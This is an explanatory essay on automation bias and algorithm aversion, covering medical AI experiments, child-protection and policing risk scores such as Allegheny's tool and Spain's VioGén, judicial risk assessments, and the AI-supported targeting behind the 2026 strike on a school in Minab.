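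In 560 judgements with the AI, the experts moved their estimate across the decision threshold to agree with it 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 38. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. Although more of these changes were bad than good, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

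The 7 per cent is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right. A more informative figure would be how often experts switched when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, for example, the experts would have switched in a quarter of them. Some of the 38 changes may also be unrelated to the AI, because the same expert can give a slightly different estimate two weeks later, and the study had no group that judged the images twice without help.

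The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They made 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it, but the switches made under the limit left them an average of 28 points from the true percentage, compared with 19 points for the others. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

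The total harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and how people respond when it is. Suppose a doctor would have been right on her own in 80 per cent of the cases that the tool gets wrong, but follows the tool in half of the cases she would have got right. If the tool errs in 30 per cent of cases, as it did in the main part of the mammography experiment, it changes 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12 per cent of her decisions from right to wrong. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, it changes only 0.8 per cent of them, even though she is just as biased.

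A recent trial found an even lower rate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. The pathologists were less accurate with the AI in 32 observations, and only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

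A Swedish breast-screening trial offers a similar contrast with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Some of the radiologists using AI presumably followed wrong advice at times, but screening with AI detected more cancer overall.

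This is reassuring for tools that are rarely wrong where people use them, but less reassuring for a tool whose accuracy has dropped unnoticed, because its users may keep trusting it as much as before.

### Good advice that people reject

In other experiments, people would have done better to follow the tool more often. One trial that Sánchez describes gave some doctors access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, for difficult diagnoses. They scored 76 per cent, and doctors with conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did no better than the model alone.

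Some of this may come from not knowing how to ask a language model questions. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues avoided that problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by giving professional radiologists an AI's estimated probabilities for diseases on chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The researchers compared each radiologist's final probability with the result of correctly combining the AI's estimate and the radiologist's own reading, and found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

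The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a suspicious shadow multiplies those odds by four. The odds are then 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. If the AI's estimate rests on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. She can therefore be too slow to change her mind when the AI disagrees with her and too confident when it agrees.

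*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, showed how such reluctance can develop. In one task, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Participants seemed to lose confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

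The term "algorithm aversion" now covers a general reluctance to use algorithms, but the original finding is narrower. People were quite willing to use the model before they had seen it make mistakes.

### One tool, two kinds of error

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, produced both too much and too little reliance in the same people. Forty-six British participants without specialist knowledge had to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers told them that colds were the most common and dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two tools, both before and after seeing its advice. One tool had learned from equal numbers of each disease. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. Both were right in exactly half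 of the cases shown.

Participants accepted 55 per cent of the corrections they needed from the balanced tool, but only 12 per cent from the skewed one. They resisted 58 per cent of the balanced tool's wrong advice and 75 per cent of the skewed tool's. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong with the skewed tool and begun to discount its advice even when it was right.

To see how much this could matter, apply these rates to the 1,000 cases in the earlier table. They give about 135 errors with the balanced tool and 198 with the skewed one, compared with 200 for the person alone. (People would presumably accept more advice from a tool that was right nine times in ten.)

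The skewed tool's advice still made participants more likely to choose dengue. Over the course of the experiment, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice, which suggests that they had absorbed the tool's pattern. The researchers connect this with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common each disease is. In an office that predicts rare harms, a tool that overpredicts them could lead staff to do the same, even if they reject much of its advice.

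Some of the rejection was reasonable, however. Much of the skewed tool's correct advice was presumably a diagnosis of dengue. A participant who rejected it because dengue was very rare in Europe was using the base rate sensibly. The study still counted this as under-reliance, because dengue was much more common among its cases than in the population the researchers had described.

### Civil servants and the public

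Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public administration and did not find it. Their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the 1,345 were civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

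In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this may be because the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

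These results are good evidence against the idea that people especially defer to machines in such decisions. They do not show that participants gave the algorithm the right weight, because they could have given too much weight to both sources. When a county adds a score to a decision previously made without advice, the relevant comparison is between advice and no advice. Klingbeil and colleagues did find that participants deferred more to AI than to experts, but in a game about cooperation. The two findings may differ because of the task or because of what each group of participants believed about AI.

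In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how people's reliance on AI advice varies with their knowledge of AI. Participants identified aircraft in pictures, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

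If this pattern holds for professionals, a short introduction to AI could make some users more likely to defer to it. But the survey's respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about experienced targeting analysts. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues followed wrong advice despite their training.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which cases researchers examine. The doctor whose typical error is 10 percentage points should give a weight of 0.8 to a tool whose typical error is 5. If she relies on the tool too little and gives it a weight of 0.5, her typical error falls to 5.6 points, which is still higher than the tool's own 5 and the 4.5 she could achieve with the right weight.

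In a case where her first estimate is exactly right and the tool's is 30 points too high, she moves halfway and ends up 15 points too high. A researcher who studied only cases like this would find that wrong advice makes her much less accurate, and might well conclude that she relies on the tool too much. Experiments with planted errors have this weakness. They show that errors pass from tool to user, but that happens with anyone who gives the tool any weight, so further evidence is needed to show that the weight is too high. The flight simulator experiment had that evidence, because the students could see gauges that they knew were infallible.

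Other differences seem to reflect how people really behave. People tend to follow a tool too much when checking takes effort, when they are busy with something else and when the tool has been right so far. They tend to follow it too little after they have seen it fail, or when they have already formed an opinion. Both problems could occur in one office with the same tool, if new staff trust it because they have never seen it fail and longer-serving colleagues ignore it because they remember one bad case.

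This makes it risky to judge a change by over-reliance alone. Suppose a stern warning about automation bias leads the person in the earlier example to resist 90 per cent of wrong advice, up from 75, but to accept only 35 per cent of the corrections she needs, down from 50. Her total errors rise from 130 to 145, even though her over-reliance falls from 20 cases to 8.

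## Reliance on risk scores in courts, child protection and policing

Most participants in experiments on automation bias know that researchers are watching and that nobody will be hurt by a wrong choice. Professionals may behave differently at work, but researchers could not ethically test this by showing them wrong scores about real children. In Allegheny County, a technical fault accidentally showed professionals such scores.

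### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When the screening tool went live in August 2016, the county's database sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real data, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017.

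At that time, the tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of the cases with this label, so they clearly did not follow it automatically. But they still investigated 57 per cent of the cases labelled in error. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because a correct score just below the cut-off is still high and the caller may have described something alarming.

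Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60 per cent of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The investigators had not seen the scores, so this is good evidence that the screeners had found families who needed attention.

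The screeners did not ignore the tool either. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group. Within this group, a lower displayed score made almost no difference to the investigation rate, so the displayed scores can't fully explain the rise. Perhaps the tool prompted screeners to look harder at families' records, where the correct information was still available.

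*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which screeners do not seem to have trusted their risk-scoring tool much. They said they had received little information about how it worked and found it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. They had even made a game of working out how it behaved.

### Overrides and racial disparities

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the county's actual investigations with a hypothetical in which it investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk and nobody else. The table shows the percentage of children investigated in each case.

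| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

The screeners' overrides therefore made the decisions much less unequal than they would have been if the screeners had followed the tool's ratings. But the size of the difference depends on the hypothetical rule, under which the county would have investigated 58 per cent of all children, more than it actually did. If the rule had covered only the cases labelled mandatory, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

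The same analysis shows that correcting the data can reverse a comparison of accuracy. In the original version, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the screeners using it for 46.5 per cent. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the screeners for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also objected to the comparison itself, because it judges screeners on how well they predict whether a court will remove a child, which is not what they are trying to do.

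In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared screeners' decisions with and without the tool, using almost 80,000 referrals, mainly about neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards, and it shrank most, by 6.0 points, among referrals with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate.

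These findings are compatible, because screeners and the tool can each reduce the disparity that the other would produce alone. The size of the tool's effect is uncertain, however. The overall gap partly widened again in later years, although the reduction among high scores lasted. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, and a comparison of earlier and later years can pick up the effects of other changes in the county.

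Errors seem to have fallen too. The share of referrals that screeners closed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for White children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 25 to 20 per cent of referrals for Black children and from 22 to 18 per cent for White children. But according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), an earlier evaluation for the county found that slightly fewer children were accurately screened out, with no large or consistent racial differences in outcomes.

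### A trial that counted injuries

Courts decide on removals, so none of this shows whether fewer children were hurt. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, came much closer to showing that in a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 much like Allegheny's, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions. The county set no default, and the social workers didn't need permission to disregard the score.

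Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the tool. That figure may be imprecise, because a trial of this size can measure such a fall precisely only if admissions are fairly common. But a broader index of harm, which also drew on hospital records, improved too.

The teams achieved this by moving investigations towards children who were being harmed, particularly in complicated cases, rather than by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more high-scoring families. Notes from their meetings suggest that they spent less effort searching for a family's history and more on what had changed recently. They may also have considered whether a visit would help, which a prediction of removal does not measure. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done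 alone.

This is the best evidence so far that a harm estimate can make decisions less harmful. It also shows that a low rate of agreement with a score does not necessarily mean failure.

### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to grade the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers a list of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a grade. The grade determines how much protection the woman gets. At the lowest grades, officers may check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

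Spanish police officers keep the VioGén system's automatic risk grade in 95 per cent of cases, according to Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, which audits algorithms, reverse-engineered the system because the interior ministry did not act on its offer of an internal audit. It concluded that the police were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. But the 95 per cent figure is old, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a study from 2014.

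The figure also does not show automation bias by itself. Officers might have chosen the same grade without the software in most of those cases. They also enter the answers that the formula uses, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger could answer "yes" when unsure about a question and have no need to change the result.

Deferring to a risk score can nevertheless be fatal. In 2022 Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer worked through 35 questions, and the VioGén algorithm graded her risk as low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the grade, she went home, and her husband later killed her.

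### What deaths after a low grade can show

Such a case shows that a low grade does not guarantee safety, but it does not show how accurate the grades are. Partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 up to 25 November, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026). In 34 of these cases there was no earlier complaint on record. Because the grades are based on complaints, only the other 13 cases could provide any evidence about them.

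*VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that VioGén had 106,992 active cases at the time. About 1 per cent of active cases have a high or extreme grade, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026). If that share holds nationally, about 1,070 women are in the top two grades and 105,900 are in the lower grades. Even if a woman in the top two grades were 20 times as likely to be killed as a woman in the lower grades, we would expect about 11 of 13 deaths to occur in the lower grades, because they contain so many more women.

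If protection works, it makes the numbers look worse still. When police save a woman with a high grade, she is not counted among the deaths, so a larger share of the remaining deaths follows low grades. Some deaths also have little to do with the grade. Eight of the women killed in 2026 had restraining orders, so a court had already recognised the danger.

A fair test would follow all the women in each grade, including those whom nobody attacked again. One attempt at a test used the F1 score, which combines *P*, the share of flagged cases that really are high-risk, with *R*, the share of high-risk cases that the tool flags:

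F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

*Identifying Risk Patterns in Brazilian Police Reports Preceding Femicides* (2024) reports an F1 of 10 per cent for VioGén and 14 per cent for a machine-learning program on high-risk cases. Both figures are low, as F1 is for almost any tool when the harm is rare. A hypothetical tool that catches 80 per cent of harms and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless cases has an F1 of about 7 per cent at a base rate of 0.5 per cent.

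Even a complete follow-up would miss attacks that women do not report. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues suspected that women born abroad return to the police less often after a first complaint, which would make them look safer than they are. Killings are much harder to miss than assaults. Between 2015 and 2021, killings after an earlier complaint were five times as common among women born abroad as among women born in Spain, presumably relative to the size of each group. Deaths can therefore reveal a gap in the records, but they can't measure the tool's overall accuracy.

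### The 2025 protocol

VioGén-2, a new version of the platform, started in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). New rules for using it, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect in the summer of 2025. They abolished the lowest of the five risk grades, "no risk detected", and kept low, medium, high and extreme. *Instrucción 1/2025* acknowledged that some women given the abolished grade were later attacked, some of them seriously.

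Abolishing the grade removes a misleading label but does not by itself make the ranking more accurate. Other changes may do more. Officers must check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, where they can, and answer "not known" as rarely as possible. They must finish the assessment before she leaves the police station. The system must also alert judges and prosecutors to cases that could become lethal.

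The officer makes the final decision and can disagree with the grade. The formula does not learn from new cases, which makes it predictable, but someone has to revise it when conditions change. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the interior ministry has analysed dozens of killings and attempted killings and is preparing another protocol with new risk factors. The next government will have to introduce it.

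An analysis of killings can suggest possible risk factors, but choosing among them also requires a comparison with women who were not attacked. If 60 per cent of the killers had threatened suicide, such threats would be a useful warning sign only if the other men in the system had made them at a lower rate, such as 5 per cent.

Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because so few cases were graded high or extreme risk. The low share is a reasonable ground for a review but not evidence of an error, because the right share depends on how many women face that much danger and how many the police can protect closely.

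### How judges depart from scores

Judges have shown more resistance. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation. The scores affected sentences, and an earlier version of the paper reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The state had introduced the scores to lower the prison population, but incarceration did not fall overall, according to a summary of Stevenson's talk in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

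The judges' departures followed a pattern, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves more leniency than a 40-year-old who committed the same offence. A judge who gives the younger defendant a shorter sentence may have judged the risk correctly. Whether this departure helps depends on the purpose of sentencing, which can't be determined by measuring accuracy.

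Departures from risk scores are harder to defend when they fall unevenly on defendants with the same score. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of her study, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in pretrial detention widened after Kentucky's judges started to use risk scores. One reason was that judges in counties with more White residents followed the scores more often, so White defendants would have benefited more from recommendations of leniency even if each judge had treated everyone alike. The other was that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

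Suppose that a tool recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 White defendants, all of whom have low scores. If judges override the recommendation for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the White ones, they create a gap of 10 percentage points in release rates that was not in the recommendations. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners' overrides reduced the racial disparity. Overrides can therefore increase or reduce disparities, and an office that allows them has to check their effect.

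The Dane County bail trial described earlier most clearly shows a judge's own decisions. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a defendant to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a judge could accept, modify or ignore the resulting recommendation. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined, in effect at random, whether the judge saw the recommendation.

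Seeing the recommendation made the judge only slightly more likely to agree with it and did not reduce errors. In 21 per cent of the cases decided without it, the judge required no cash bail although the tool recommended cash bail, while the reverse happened in only about 10 per cent, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues. These departures probably did no harm on average, because the recommendations alone were worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The New York program described earlier ranked defendants much better than judges did, so judges who ignored it might do real damage.

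*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the analysis of the trial published in 2020 covers just one judge, which is a serious limitation because another judge might follow every recommendation or none. The researchers have since run a second trial, in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) says that they recorded all the information the judges had, which makes it easier to estimate how well judges alone, the tool alone, and judges with the tool would do.

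### What makes people follow a score

The settings differ in many ways at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference matters. The evidence is strongest for default rules. Allegheny's tool had its largest effect on disparities where a high score triggers an investigation unless a supervisor agrees otherwise. The trial by Grimon and Mills had no default, and high scores did not lead to more investigations. A default gives a tool more influence whether or not the tool is accurate.

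Allegheny's screeners could correct wrong scores probably because they had other evidence. They had the caller's account and the original records, so a score of 4 looked wrong for a family with a long history of neglect. A Spanish police officer often has little beyond the answers that went into the formula. If the woman is too frightened to mention a weapon, the officer won't know about it and the score won't reflect it. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that Spain's specialist units for assessing victims are overloaded or do not yet exist in some places. The prosecutor she interviewed still called VioGén-2 a "good" tool.

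Even good evidence can be of little help to people who don't have time to use it. Allegheny's score draws on records that screeners can open but may not have time to read. None of these field studies varied how much time people had, so the best evidence about time pressure still comes from experiments like the one with pathologists.

Blame could matter as much as evidence. Let *q* be the probability, in a professional's own view, that the tool is wrong about a case. Let *b* be the blame she expects if she follows the tool and it is wrong, and *B* the blame if she overrides it and it was right. Following it costs her *qb* on average and overriding it costs (1 − *q*)*B*, so if she wants only to protect herself she should override it when

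*q* > *B* / (*B* + *b*).

If a professional would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the tool and for wrongly following it, she overrides it when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding it would bring three times as much blame, she has to be 75 per cent sure that it is wrong. If she is 60 per cent sure that a woman's risk grade is too low, she would leave it unchanged, because she could say afterwards that she had followed the system.

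This is only a model. None of the studies measured blame, and the model doesn't fit every setting well. A Spanish officer who raises a grade unnecessarily wastes some police time, while one who leaves it too low may be held responsible for a death, so fear of blame ought to make officers raise grades often. The judge in Dane County was more lenient than the tool about twice as often as stricter, although a defendant who commits a crime after release attracts far more attention than one who is jailed needlessly. Judges are used to defending their own decisions, and a risk score may do little to change that.

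Experience doing the job without the tool may also help people catch its errors. Allegheny's screeners had all learned to read a family's records before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether screeners hired later would catch the same mistakes.

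## AI-supported targeting and the strike on a school in Minab

Allegheny's screeners could check a score against other evidence, but an officer who approves targets in another country may have only satellite images and a database entry that a stranger wrote years ago. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using an AI platform called the Maven Smart System to help choose targets, and people involved in the Pentagon's internal review have reportedly said that some staff trusted it too much.

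### What Maven does and what people still do

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that Palantir built for the Pentagon. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one map. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources by 2024. Image-recognition programs search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can select a target and compare the weapons that could reach it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

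The platform also contains a language model, which at the start of the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by Semafor's technology editor (Albergotti, 2026), describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

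People still perform several steps. Analysts confirm or reject the labels that the image-recognition programs produce. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes a long-standing process for targets planned in advance, in which staff nominate a site, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Much of this work relies on a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of sites. Each site has a number and an office responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

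The main benefit of the platform is the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, a team with 100 hours to prepare ten targets would spend three hours on analysis, or 18 minutes per target. If software did all the collecting, the team could spend ten hours analysing each target, or keep to 18 minutes and prepare 333 targets.

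American forces seem to have used much of the saving from Maven to strike more targets. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show that a wall had separated the two since 2015, and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. On the morning of the strike, teachers were phoning parents to pick up their children because bombs had begun to fall on Tehran.

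The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike on a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had done it, and the military has not formally accepted responsibility.

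Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The monitoring group Airwars spent months identifying victims and named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It estimates the total at between 157 and 168 (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). The UN mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Iranian state media reported at least 175 in the first weeks, though Associated Press attributes a figure of 168 to the same media, and CNN attributes to them a toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower counts are probably more reliable, because Airwars has a name for each of the 157.

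### How the school stayed on the target list

Almost everything published about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They agree that the military's records still described the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Several officials told The Washington Post and CNN that the intelligence was out of date. One source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* called it "obviously old info". Early accounts differed on details. One person told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

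According to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, an American intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019 using a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

The databases did contain more general warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to have enough targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

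Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. Rechecking them may still have been possible. If a proper check took an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one 40-hour week, though the two hours are a guess and the database holds far more than 1,000 sites. In the weeks before the attack, planners spent some of the available time adding hundreds of locations to the list.

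The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that these cuts stopped the center's work on updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He said the lists were well known to be out of date. Bloomberg reported in September that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the Minab site before the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

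No published account gives the planners' casualty estimate, if they made one. A careful calculation would probably not have helped, because the building was listed as a Guard facility, so nobody inside it would have counted as a civilian under the military's formula.

The officer who led the Pentagon's investigation submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. As of early July, it had also not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Until the findings come out, the public can't check the anonymous accounts against the records.

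### Was the software to blame?

Albergotti reported in March that people, not AI, were responsible for the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the naval compound was probably on a list of Iranian targets that Central Command had compiled over decades. Human analysts had either missed small changes in satellite images or failed to record that the compound contained a school. The school was easy to find, even through a search of Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human team.

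Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, blames the Pentagon as an institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She points out that American forces made similar mistakes in Afghanistan without this software. They killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul in 2021. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. Crootof argues that the Pentagon had policies and about 166 staff to prevent such errors, and then got rid of both.

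Crootof thinks the software can contribute to harm because AI can spread a bad record through many strikes very quickly, and people tend to defer to machines even when their job is to correct them. Crootof's example of this deference is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. The example is imperfect because the crew also disregarded correct output. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

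Bloomberg's September investigation describes a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

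The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. A human analyst could have left the entry out of date, Maven could have recommended the site based on that entry, and hurried staff could have accepted the recommendation. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the software made any difference. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the review than Albergotti's and spoke six months later, when more was known. But they were anonymous too, and officials under investigation might have a motive to blame the software.

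The mistake in the Minab strike was about what the building was for. Maven's modest accuracy at recognising objects from the air has little to do with this, because nobody needed help to see that there was a building at the site.

### Testing the case for automation bias

To show that automation bias contributed to the Minab strike, an investigator would have to establish that staff had evidence against Maven's recommendation or could reasonably have found it. The investigator would also have to show that staff set this evidence aside, or never looked for it, because of the recommendation.

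The analyst's note from 2019 does not meet the first condition, because staff working from the target database had no link to it and no reason to think it existed. The note was lost because of a record-keeping failure, and staff would not have found it by being more sceptical of Maven.

The satellite images and the business listings meet that standard, since a targeting analyst could have found them in a few minutes. But nobody has reported whether the people who reviewed the site looked at recent images. If they did not, they may have trusted Maven, or they may have trusted the official database, as their predecessors did before Maven existed.

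The warnings are the clearest example of evidence that was available to users. They did not identify the building as a school, but they showed that its entry might be wrong. According to CNN's sources, the warnings were set aside in the rush. A commander who knows that a list is unreliable and uses it to save time has accepted a risk to civilians. That may be reckless, but it is automation bias only if the software made the risk look smaller than it was.

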